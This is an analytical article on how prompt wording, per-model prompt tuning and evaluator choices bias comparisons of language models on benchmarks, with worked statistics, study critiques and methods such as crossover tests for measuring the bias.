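Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four programs for testing models on GPQA Diamond. Each used a different template, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are, ranged from 0 to 1. One program, OpenAI's simple-evals, uses the same question template for every model but varies the system message, a separate set of instructions. GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1 get one short sentence, two Claude models get a long text, and reasoning models get no system message.

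Epoch AI also collected figures on how much such choices can change a score. An API is the connection a program uses to send prompts to a model.

| What varied | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss scored 74% to 80% |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| OpenAI's Responses API instead of the common standard | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
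| MiniMax's own API instead of the common standard | tau-bench (helping a simulated user) | 23 points |

The differences in the first row may be due to chance, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much. Agent software has a larger effect partly because it comes with its own prompts and tools. The figures for the two APIs come from the companies that offer them. Still, an evaluator who standardises only the benchmark's template may have controlled one of the smaller sources of variation.

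Open models add another complication because many companies host them. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts cut replies short or returned errors, which this experiment counted as wrong answers. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators who hurry to test a new model just after its release may therefore underestimate it.

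Equal settings can also limit what a comparison measures. Mai and colleagues turned off thinking wherever they could and excluded models that always think. This made conditions more equal, but the leaderboard can't show how models compare when they reason.

Sometimes the wording has to differ between models. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* tested thirteen models on questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers told ordinary models to reply with only a single letter, and told reasoning models to think briefly and finish with an answer line. Telling every model to reply with only a letter could have prevented the reasoning models from working as intended.

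### Fewer choices to bend

A shared prompt also limits how much evaluators can influence the result, knowingly or not. An evaluator who writes thirteen prompts can put more work into some than others, as the image-classification researchers did when they tuned their own methods but not the baseline. The medical study used one fairly simple prompt per task to reduce the variation that researchers introduce by optimising prompts. Epoch AI warns that customising the test software for each model risks tuning the software to the benchmark.

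Using one prompt for every model leaves fewer decisions to make, but each decision affects every comparison. This became a problem for HELM when *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) added chat models to a benchmark designed for models that simply continue a text. The chat models wrote too much for the automatic scoring. After some prompt engineering, the team wrapped the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 in extra instructions, but only on tasks where the model writes out an answer. The instructions included a warning that it was "critical to follow the format".

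The wrapper was a sensible fix, and the team deliberately avoided customising it for each model and task. But GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 no longer had exactly the same prompt as the other models. The team had also revised the wording to fix problems with chat models, so it had done some prompt iteration on the models it was comparing, despite the benchmark's policy of using generic prompts.

Evaluators can also influence a comparison through model settings, such as Gemini's reasoning effort, which Potash changed. Arabic.AI, the company that partnered on HELM Arabic, built the model that ranked first. Nothing suggests that the team chose its settings to help that model, but turning off thinking could easily affect which model ranks first.

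### One arbitrary draw

Even if nobody tunes the shared prompt to favor a model, it is still one wording out of many. In HELM's experiments on a reading task, one format gave Anthropic's model an accuracy of 67.3% but cut the open model BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the best format differs between models.

The choice of worked examples can matter as much. On the same reading task, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 (out of 1) with three random sets of examples. But that task was unusually sensitive. For 24 of 28 models, the typical difference between the best and worst sets was below 0.03.

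The medical study is more encouraging. Six models judged the difficulty of exam questions, and the researchers compared their judgements with how hard the questions had proved for real candidates. One prompt asked for a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, and the other showed two questions and asked which was harder. Although these tasks are quite different, only one pair of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking on each of two exams (a Kendall's tau of 0.87). Under the rating prompt, the swapped models' correlations with the true difficulty had differed by less than 0.03 on both exams. A single simple prompt may therefore be enough to rank models that are far apart.

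A prompt also reflects the models of its time, even if nobody tuned it. HELM took its number of worked examples from the work on GPT-3. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that T0++, one of the models they tested, was designed to work without any. Three years later, HELM Arabic dropped the examples, a change that would probably have suited T0++ better.

### Rerunning the test and adding models

Anyone who has the template can repeat the test or run it on another model. HELM also publishes every request and response, so outsiders can check exactly what each model was given. These checks matter because a fault in shared code can affect every model. HELM Arabic had omitted passages that some questions depended on, and the correction slightly changed some scores.

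Using a single prompt helps mainly by giving readers less to check, since an evaluator could publish thirty prompts as easily as one. Repeating a test with a slanted prompt will also reproduce the slant. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that a test will keep working, either. CRFM warns that HELM's code may break as outside APIs change and companies withdraw old models.

The savings in money and computing are clearer, though smaller than they may seem. The original HELM required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. With a shared prompt, adding a thirty-first model would require only running that model, with no prompt search and no retesting of the others. HELM sent about 600,000 queries to a typical commercial model. If a prompt search took 3,400 evaluations, as one GEPA run did in the chess study, searching separately for each of HELM's 42 tasks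 would take about 143,000, or roughly a quarter more. On a small benchmark, the search could take far more evaluations than the test. Writing and checking separate prompts by hand would also take a lot of work.

### Is coping with the prompt part of the test?

Liang and colleagues treated prompts as user behaviour, not as something to optimise. On that view, a model that needs special wording is less useful, and its lower score is part of the result. *VHELM* (2024), a version of HELM for models that read images, includes no worked examples in its prompts because lay people usually don't include them.

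HELM Lite applies the same reasoning to format. A person can understand a right answer in the wrong format, but a program that uses the output may fail, so the team considered it fair to deduct points. They attributed GPT-4 Turbo's lower rank than GPT-4 to weaker instruction following. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had the best score on the medical questions. A ranking that mixes knowledge with the ability to follow a format is not much help to a reader who wants to know which model has more medical knowledge.

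Mizrahi and colleagues proposed averaging a model's scores over many wordings of a prompt. If the aim is to measure how well models perform with ordinary wording, this average is a much better measure than a score from a single wording.

Prompt iteration weakens this argument further. If understanding the instructions is part of the test, then rewriting an instruction because the development model misunderstood it excuses a failure that should count against that model.

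### Untuned, tuned on one, tuned on all

These arguments are strongest for a short prompt that nobody tuned, and weaker for a prompt that the evaluator tuned on one of the compared models. A prompt tuned on all of them falls between the two.

| Argument | Untuned | Tuned on one compared model | Tuned on all compared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model varies | Yes, though the fit varies by chance | No, the fit favours one model | Mostly |
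| Anyone can rerun the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few choices to bend | Yes | No | Partly |
| Adding a model is cheap | Yes | Yes | No |
| It tests ordinary wording | Yes, if the wording is ordinary | Weakly | Weakly |

Tuning on all models gets only "partly" for choices because the evaluator still decides how much each model counts and when to stop.

We can quantify the first row with the earlier example of models A and B (standard deviations of 3 points, a correlation of 0.3, the best of ten wordings). The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference between the reported gap and the average gap over all wordings. The last column averages the gap over 16 benchmarks, with independently written prompts but the same development model or models throughout.

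| Shared prompt | Average shift towards A | Typical error, one benchmark | Typical error, 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Tuned on A | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Tuned on the average of A and B | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

On one benchmark, an untuned prompt is only moderately better than one tuned on A, because a random wording can easily favour either model. Over many benchmarks, the random errors mostly cancel, but the bias towards A remains. (They would cancel less well in HELM, whose templates resemble one another.)

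Tuning the shared prompt on both models raises their scores without making the measured gap between them more accurate. If A and B are equally sensitive to wording, their average score carries no information about the difference between them, so picking the prompt with the highest average gives no better estimate of the gap than picking one at random. Tuning can still help in practice by exposing faults, such as a contradictory instruction, that an untuned prompt might contain.

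That even-handedness lasts only as long as the list of models stays the same. Suppose the evaluator tunes the prompt on the average of five models, all with the same standard deviation and correlations as above, and later adds a sixth. The tuning raises each original model's score by 3.1 points but the sixth model's by only 2.1, which puts the sixth at a one-point disadvantage. To remove it, the evaluator would have to tune the prompt again with all six models and rerun the whole comparison.

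## What changes when each model gets its own tuned prompt?

If an evaluator tunes a separate prompt for each model, no model is tested with a prompt written to fix another model's mistakes. But the scores then depend on how well the evaluator tuned each prompt, as well as on the models.

### How the search works

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used a typical form of per-model optimisation. The team, from the software company SAP and Stanford, ran the search separately for each model and task:

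1. The search starts from the prompt that all the models share.
2. The model under test answers a batch of five training items.
3. A second model, called the critic, gives feedback on the result and proposes a new instruction. GPT-4o was the critic throughout.
4. The model answers up to 100 validation items with the new instruction. The program keeps the instruction only if it scores higher than the previous one.
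5. After up to 24 proposals, the model answers the test items with the last instruction that the program kept.

The training items suggest edits, the validation items choose between them, and the test items should play no part until the end.

The earlier formula shows what this does to the gap between two models. If each model gets the best of its own K candidates, A gains c(K) × sA and B gains c(K) × sB, so

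shift = c(K) × (sA − sB)

The correlation r no longer affects the gap, and two models that are equally sensitive to the prompt gain equally from tuning. But if A's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts and B's have 1, choosing the best of ten prompts for each model still shifts the gap by an average of 3.1 points in A's favor.

Whether that counts as bias depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a model-centred evaluation, as Sadjoli and colleagues define it, the model should be able to work with any prompt, so the prompt stays fixed and only the model varies. In an application-centred evaluation, the evaluator also optimises the prompt to find the best pair of model and prompt. A company that will tune its own prompt for whichever model it buys can benefit from A's extra 3.1 points, but someone who types ordinary requests probably can't.

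### Five models on eight datasets

Sadjoli and colleagues compared five models released in 2024, whose names they withheld. Three were commercial, and two were open models with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. They ranked the models on three public datasets and five of their own, before and after tuning the instructions, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Dataset | Task | Test items | Kendall's tau |
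|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | Exam questions | 833 | 0.40 |
| Text-to-SQL | Turn a request into a database query | 56 | 0.00 |
| Digital Assistant Routing | Sort requests into three types | 158 | 0.95 |
| Copilot Help Docs | Answer from product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Copilot Consultancy | Answer as a company consultant | 74 | −0.40 |
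| EDDE | Extract data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | | 0.23 |

A tau of 0.23 means nearly four in ten pairs of models changed order. The team also tuned instructions and worked examples together on the three public datasets, and the mean tau there was 0.36. They conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first tune a prompt for each candidate.

Some of the changes were far too large to be luck. On the delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In one example from that dataset, it had been returning empty values, and the new instructions stopped this. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and moved from joint third to first.

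But tau compares only the rankings, and many of the models started very close together. On GSM8K, all five scored between 80.7% and 85.0% before tuning, and with 300 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. On the consultancy task, four of the five were within 2.4 points of each other on just 74 questions. New test questions could have reordered those models even with the prompts unchanged. The team also ran each search only once, so how much the results vary between searches is unknown.

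The Text-to-SQL scores also appear to come almost entirely from items used to choose the prompt. The dataset has only 56 items, and the team tested on all of them, but the search also used 47 for training and 7 for validation. Model E gained 10 points on this task, more than any other model, but it is unknown how much of that gain would carry over to new requests.

Sadjoli and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one critic and two optimisers, tested no reasoning models, and didn't try one model's tuned prompt on another. Without such transfer tests, their rankings can't show whether the models needed separate prompts or just a better shared one.

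### Would a better shared prompt have done as well?

Much of the improvement in the team's examples came from clearer answer formats. In one GSM8K problem, the smallest model's response ended with the correct answer, that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years, but the scoring program took 10 as the answer. The tuned prompt fixed this with an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which isn't specific to any one model.

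The study's own figures allow a rough test. As a baseline for tuned examples, the team added randomly chosen worked examples to the original prompt. The table compares the five models' average score under each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | GSM8K | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 90.3% |
| Original plus random examples | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| Instructions tuned for each model | 87.8% | 96.2% |
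| Instructions and examples tuned for each model | 88.9% | 94.9% |

On both datasets, random examples raised the average more than either kind of tuning did. Two of the five models did slightly better on GSM8K with their own tuned instructions than with the random examples, and the other three did worse. (The comparison leaves out MMLU because the study's table repeats the GSM8K scores there.)

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), including two of HELM's developers, studied the same question on HELM in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The current version, retitled *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, covers six models and seven benchmarks. Scores rose by 6% on average over HELM's fixed prompts, and the model rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

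The first version, with four models, shows where such gains come from. It compared HELM's original prompt with four alternatives. One put the same instruction into a new layout, and another also asked the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). These two were the same for every model, while the other two came from optimisers run separately for each model. BFRS collects the model's own successful answers and looks for a set of up to three that work well as examples. MIPROv2 also rewrites the instructions, and one of its prompts told the model it was working in a busy emergency room and a patient's life might depend on its accuracy.

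Averaged over the models and benchmarks, the new layout alone scored 64.9%, barely more than HELM's prompt. Asking for reasoning raised the average to 68.5%. The two optimisers reached 68.6%, so tuning a separate prompt for each model added about a tenth of a point.

The changes in rank have the same explanation. Three pairs of models swapped places when the team used each model's best result from the five prompts. All three had already swapped under the shared request for reasoning:

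| Lead, in points | HELM's prompt | Shared reasoning prompt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3-mini, MMLU-Pro | −0.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | −2.9 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3-mini, medical calculations | −13.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

In the six-model version, too, the shared reasoning prompt changes the same five rankings by itself. The study is therefore good evidence that HELM's prompts, which didn't ask for reasoning, put some models at a disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that each model needs its own prompt. A request to reason helped o3-mini less than it helped Claude because o3-mini reasons without being asked.

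Some effects of tuning were larger than the average suggests. On MMLU-Pro, BFRS raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points compared with the shared reasoning prompt. On GPQA, the same optimiser lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.2 points, and MIPROv2 lowered it by 4.7.

Aali and colleagues argue mathematically that wording should matter less when a model reasons before answering. A new prompt changes how likely the model is to follow each line of reasoning. If the prompt affects the answer only through that reasoning, the probabilities of the answers can't shift by more than those of the reasoning. The model's preferred answer can then change only if its lead over the next one is less than twice that shift. They also say that reasoning widens this lead, but they don't measure it. The argument doesn't cover instructions that act directly on the answer, as format rules do, and this is one of the most common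 effects of rewording.

### Were the test questions held out?

The team picked each model's best prompt using the same test scores it reported, so luck can inflate the "best of five" scores. By the noise estimate used earlier, the best of five equally good prompts would score about 0.8 points above their average by luck on 1,000 questions, and 1.5 points above it on 308. On MedBullets, a set of 308 medical questions, o3-mini scored between 81.2% and 82.5% with the five prompts, which is about the spread that luck alone would produce. The reported changes in rank depend on how the best prompts were picked, but the first version's average gain of 4% doesn't, because the team calculated it from the mean of the three reasoning prompts.

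A second doubt concerns the questions that the optimisers used. Aali and colleagues say that neither optimiser ever saw the test set. For two of the seven benchmarks, the numbers make this hard to believe:

| Benchmark | Training items | Validation items | Total used in tuning | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 358 | 90 | 448 | 446 |
| MedBullets | 246 | 62 | 308 | 308 |

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a benchmark of 448 questions, the same number the optimisers used. If 446 are in the test, only two remain for tuning. MedBullets leaves even less room for tuning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) introduced the dataset with 308 questions in total. The public files contain two sets of 308, but *Medmarks* (2026) explains that both hold the same questions, one with four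 answer options and the other with five.

For both benchmarks, the tuning data look like an 80/20 split of the whole dataset, which would mean that nearly all the test questions were used in the search. This could easily happen by mistake. The files for GPQA label its questions "train", and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.eval_datasets.gpqa*, a program for testing models, loads them under that name. A program that loads GPQA's training data would therefore get the benchmark itself. Comparing the questions in the tuning and test sets would show whether they overlap.

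Any overlap seems to have had little effect on the scores. In the four-model results, BFRS beat the shared reasoning prompt by an average of 0.1 points on GPQA and matched its average on MedBullets. MIPROv2 was 0.6 points worse on GPQA and 0.3 points better on MedBullets. In the legal classification task described earlier, feedback on the test items had a much larger effect. One possible reason is that these optimisers could include only three worked examples, so few answers could appear directly in the prompts.

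### What counts as equal effort?

Comparing models fairly with tuned prompts requires an equally good prompt search for each model. Suppose the scores of models A and B both vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, but the evaluator tries 20 prompts for A and 5 for B. A then gains 5.6 points and B gains 3.5, so the extra attempts alone shift the gap by 2.1 points in A's favor. The evaluator might try more prompts for A because they know it better or because it is cheaper to run.

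Tuning effort can still differ when each model gets the same number of candidate prompts. In the chess study, where tuning moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from third place to first, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote much longer replies, so the same number of trial answers would require about a hundred times as much output from Luna. With equal output budgets, Flash Lite would get many more trials. An evaluator could instead keep tuning until each model stops improving, but a search can stall because the optimiser fails to propose a better prompt, even if one exists.

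Even a shared limit on reply length can affect models unequally. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a test of twelve models on GPQA Diamond, with replies limited to 2,048 tokens. The limit cut off many replies from two Gemini models because their written reasoning was too long. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 103 unreadable answers and scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, although 86% of its readable answers were right.

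The evaluators then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and reran only the questions with unreadable answers, which left 13 unreadable for each of the two models. The Gemini models now had a higher limit on those questions than any model had in the first run. That seems fairer than leaving the replies cut off, but "equal" can mean either the same limit for every model or enough tokens for each model to finish.

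The critic model that rewrites the prompts can also suit some models better than others. When Sadjoli and colleagues tuned instructions and examples together, Model A's score on OpenbookQA fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. GPT-4o's prompt described a high-stakes international quiz and asked for reasoning before the answer. In the example the team gives, Model A's reasoning was correct, but its response lacked the answer line needed for scoring. On MMLU, Model E answered the worked examples in the rewritten prompt as well as the real question, and the scoring program took the first answer, which belonged to an example. The team suspects that GPT-4o wrote the prompt as though Model E would recognise examples without an explicit label.

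Both drops reflect how well GPT-4o writes prompts for another model, as well as how well that model follows them. The experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 showed that a stronger prompt writer can add 9 points or more. If one model gets a prompt writer that suits it and another doesn't, the difference between their scores can be larger than the bias that per-model optimisation was meant to remove.

Chance still affects the comparison when both models get equal tuning effort. If a separate search for each model picks the best of ten candidate prompts, and the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, each winning score will vary by about 1.8 points from one search to another, and the gap between the models will vary by about 2.5 points. That is less than the 3.5 points for one random shared wording at r = 0.3, but still enough to reverse a close result.

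### Choosing the prompts to choose the winner

When each model has its own prompt, an evaluator who favours one model has more ways to help it. In Aali and colleagues' published results, across only five prompts, GPT-4o scored from 81.1% to 90.7% on GSM8K and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored from 77.3% to 84.2%. Comparing GPT-4o's best score with Gemini's worst puts GPT-4o ahead by 13.4 points, while comparing Gemini's best with GPT-4o's worst puts Gemini ahead by 3.1 points. An evaluator who reported only one prompt per model could therefore support either conclusion with accurate numbers.

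In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested this on a whole leaderboard of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search, group or compare them. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. On the MTEB benchmark, the instruction can come from the task or from whoever submits the model, so developers can pick one that gives a high score.

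The researchers had three language models write instructions for eleven tasks and checked by hand that the instructions made sense. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 40 instructions per task, averaging about eight words each. They ran six open embedding models with every instruction and simulated how picking instructions selectively would affect the combined ranking.

In the first simulation, one model used its best instruction for each task and the others kept their reported results. When bge-large was that model, it rose from fifth place to third. In the second simulation, one model used its best instructions and all the others used their worst. Any of the six models could then come first, including bge-small, which was last on the normal leaderboard.

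The second result describes what one party could do if it chose every model's prompt, as someone running a comparison does. No single developer could produce it on MTEB, because each controls only its own model's instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that it is an upper limit on manipulation, not a forecast.

The first simulation is closer to ordinary practice, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. For most models, the reported scores were above the median for the instructions tested. But bge-large's rise may be partly fair, because the default results for its model family were unusually low on three of the tasks. A better prompt for those tasks would correct an error as well as improve the model's rank.

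Neither simulation gives every model its best instruction at once, so neither shows how the models would rank under fair per-model optimisation. The models are also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and they don't write answers. Chat models have the same general problem, though the changes in rank could be smaller or larger.

Outsiders can check a comparison with separate prompts only if the evaluator fixes the optimiser, the budget and the stopping rule before running any model.

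### Testing what a model can do at most

Some tests are meant to find the most a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against others. A developer may want to know before release whether a model could carry out a cyberattack without help. If the model fails because of an awkward prompt, the developer may wrongly conclude that it is safe. After release, other people can try thousands of prompts and may find one that works.

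For this purpose, evaluators need strong elicitation, a serious attempt to get the best performance out of each model. A prompt tuned on another model can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards to any model that completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks. Model B completes 38% on average over many prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. At r = 0.3, B would complete 39.4% with the best of ten prompts chosen for A, just below the threshold, and 42.6% with the best of ten chosen for B.

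METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, takes this approach. Its *autonomy evals guide*, which it describes as an early working draft, collects tasks, software and guidelines for testing whether models could act dangerously on their own.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) proposes a way to limit the work. The evaluator does some very basic elicitation, then chooses the next step based on whether more elicitation would probably fix the remaining failures easily. A reply cut off by a token limit, as in the Gemini example, would be easy to fix, but a model's repeated choice of a hopeless plan may not be. The result should estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation, even if the evaluator hasn't done all of it.

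This makes equal effort less important, because the evaluator compares each model with a threshold rather than with other models. One model may need an afternoon of prompt work and another a week. But the evaluator has to judge which failures are easy to fix, and METR's advice is based on experience with such tests, not on controlled experiments. METR also asks evaluators to write a final report in which they address any warning signs and vouch for the result's validity.

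Active elicitation also makes an evaluation harder to game, according to METR. Developers benefit from a high score on an ordinary leaderboard, so they have reason to look for good prompts. But in a test of dangerous abilities, a low score may let them release a model sooner, so a weak prompt can be in their interest.

The errors also have different consequences. If an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score on the same tasks, luck will make the model look somewhat more capable than it is. On a leaderboard, that could put the wrong model first. In a safety test, it could lead to unnecessary safeguards, which is usually less harmful than missing a dangerous ability. But scores from such tests are a poor basis for ranking models. If one team spends a week tuning prompts for model A and another spends a day on model B, a higher score for A may reflect only the extra six days.

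## How can an evaluator prevent or measure the bias?

An evaluator can prevent much of the bias while writing the prompt. Measuring it afterward requires running the models with other prompts, because results from a single prompt can't show how the comparison would change under another.

### Writing the prompt

The preventive steps, in working order, are:

| Step | Removes | Leaves | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
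| Develop on outside models or a balanced set | Tailoring to one compared model | Tailoring to similar models | Reading several models' replies |
| Use separate items | Luck on the reported items | Real fit to the development model | Fewer reported items |
| Fix only errors any model would suffer from | Corrections for one model's habits | Valid fixes that help some models more | Some faults stay in the prompt |
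| Freeze and record the version | Influence from later results | Bias already in the wording | A few minutes per change |
| Rerun everything from earlier wordings | Mixed versions | Bias in the final wording | Up to a full run |

Tuning the prompt on a model outside the comparison may still favour the compared models that it resembles. Suppose every model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings, and the outside model's scores correlate at 0.5 with A's and 0.3 with B's. Choosing the best of ten prompts for the outside model then raises A's score by 2.3 points and B's by 1.4, which shifts the gap by 0.9 points towards A. If the evaluator instead tunes on the average of four outside models, where one correlates at 0.5 with A and all other correlations are 0.3, the shift falls to 0.3 points.

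If every suitable model is in the comparison, the evaluator can pick one from each family and read the same number of replies from each.

NAAIMES suggests dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported scores. That split suits a long search for one model's best performance, but it leaves few items for comparing models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest gap between two models that a test would detect 80% of the time. With his example values, that gap is 5.9 points for 1,000 items and 11.8 for 250. An evaluator who revises a template by hand could tune on 200 items and report on the other 800, which would make the smallest detectable gap 6.6 points. NAAIMES also notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage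 of the benchmark.

The evaluator can allow an edit only if someone who had seen no replies would agree that the draft was wrong. By this standard, the ban on world knowledge in Potash's game was a fault, but permission to use contrasts was not.

Doubtful cases need evidence from more than one model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, included a test sentence only if it misled at least two of five models from different companies. This made the sentence less likely to reflect one model's quirk. An evaluator could likewise keep a prompt edit only if at least two development models from different families make the error it fixes.

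When models lose points because of formatting, it is often better to fix the scoring than the prompt. On M-GATE's grammar task, models must answer Yes or No. If a reply begins with neither, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it and classifies the answer, without knowing which model wrote it. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this, and a manual check of about 50 per language found no mistakes.

Better scoring can't recover an answer the model never gave, so the prompt still has to state the answer format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several prompts on MMLU and excluded one that didn't ask for a letter, because many of the replies were cut off. Keeping that prompt and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance in the average score due to the choice of prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

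An evaluator who freezes the prompt, as Potash did, should give it a version number. NAAIMES recommends storing the code version with every run and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Evaluators should also record what each edit changed, why they made it and how it affected the results. Noting which model's reply led to the edit makes it much easier to check for bias later.

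If a fault turns up after the reported runs begin, every model has to answer every item again under the corrected version. With six models and 1,000 items, one late correction can require 6,000 new replies. NAAIMES therefore advises alternating small debugging runs with larger trial runs before starting the full one. If a provider has withdrawn a model, its old results can't be updated and shouldn't be ranked with the new ones.

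### A crossover test

To measure the bias in an existing prompt, the evaluator can develop a second prompt on a rival model, then test both models with both prompts. Suppose the scores on held-out items are:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned on A | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Prompt tuned on B | 70 | 73 | −3 |

Model A scores 4 points higher with its own prompt than with Model B's, and Model B scores 5 points higher with its own than with Model A's. On average, the models score 4.5 points higher with their own prompts than with each other's.

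An evaluator can measure the bias by comparing each prompt's result with this average. A's lead averages 1.5 points across the two shared prompts. It is 4.5 points above that average with the prompt tuned on A and 4.5 points below it with the prompt tuned on B. Someone who had seen only the first prompt's result would have reported a six-point lead, most of which came from the choice of development model.

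The mean gap of 1.5 points is the one to use for comparing the models under a shared prompt without favoring either. A company that will tune a prompt for whichever model it buys needs the gap when each model has its own prompt, which is 74 − 73 = 1 point. The leads of 6 and −3 points matter only to someone who will use one of these exact prompts.

If one prompt is better written and raises both models' scores equally, the 4.5 and the 1.5 don't change, but the gap between the models when each uses its own prompt does. For example, if the prompt tuned on B were 2 points better for both models, B would lead by 1 point instead of trailing by 1.

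The mean gap is neutral only if the two prompts favour their own models equally, which the four scores can't show. The scores would be the same if, for example, a neutral prompt gave A a lead of 3 points, A's prompt added 3 to that lead and B's prompt took away 6. The effects can be unequal like this when one model is more sensitive to wording. With standard deviations of 4 points for A and 2 for B, a correlation of 0.3 and ten candidate prompts per model, the earlier formula gives a mean gap 2.0 points more favourable to A than the average gap over untuned wordings.

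The same writer should tune both prompts, starting from the same draft and using the same items and number of revisions. If the writer rushes the second prompt, it may barely fit its own model, which makes the bias look smaller than it is. Choosing that prompt on too few items has a similar effect. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation was repeated under slightly different conditions, especially with small budgets. A crossover test may therefore find no own-prompt advantage only because neither prompt was well tuned.

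A full matrix for six models would take six prompts and 36 runs. The evaluator can instead tune one extra prompt on the development model's closest rival and run all six models with both prompts. That takes 12 runs, six of which the evaluator has already done.

### Intervals from paired items

Each item in the crossover test has four results, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let a₁ and a₂ be A's results with the prompts tuned on A and B, and let b₁ and b₂ be B's results with the same two prompts. For each item, the evaluator calculates:

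own-prompt advantage = [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)] / 2

mean gap = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)] / 2

gap with own prompts = a₁ − b₂

Averaging these item values gives the 4.5, 1.5 and 1 points above. Each average's standard error is the standard deviation of its item values divided by the square root of the number of items, and its 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This is Miller's method for comparing two models on the same questions, applied to four sets of results.

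The table assumes 1,000 items. Changing the prompt changes whether a model is right on about one item in six, and the two models get different results on about one in four.

| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead, prompt tuned on A | 6 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| A's lead, prompt tuned on B | −3 | −6.1 to 0.1 |
| Average own-prompt advantage | 4.5 | 2.7 to 6.3 |
| Mean gap | 1.5 | −1.0 to 4.0 |
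| Gap with own prompts | 1 | −1.9 to 3.9 |

The evaluator can be confident that tuning biased the comparison, but not that either model is better. The bias is easier to measure because the evaluator estimates it by comparing each model's scores under the two prompts, and a model usually gets the same items right under both. If the evaluator treated the four scores as independent, the interval for the own-prompt advantage would widen from ±1.8 points to ±2.8.

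Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage. Those results aren't independent, so the evaluator has to treat the passage as the unit of analysis. In Miller's data, this tripled the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, a reading test.

Testing many pairs of models also produces false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly, but only three still did after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs.

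These intervals cover how the results might change with new items and the same two prompts, but not the chance that another round of prompt writing would have produced different prompts. Messing tested intervals with this limitation on Chatbot Arena data, where language models judged pairs of replies. He built them from one judge and one prompt, then checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 78% of the time. Coverage fell further with more matches, because the intervals narrowed around the result for one judge and one prompt.

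Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, with 17 models and six kinds of agent software, each with its own instructions and tools. The fit between model and software varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals did not overlap for four pairs of neighbouring models, but once he included this variation, the intervals overlapped for all sixteen pairs.

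The crossover test has the same limitation. With the earlier values (standard deviations of 3 points, a correlation of 0.3 and ten candidates), rewriting both prompts from scratch would change the mean gap by about 2.2 points. Combined with the standard error of 1.3 points from using 1,000 items, that gives a total standard error of 2.5 points. Doubling the number of items would reduce it only to 2.4, while tuning two prompts per model would reduce it to 2.0.

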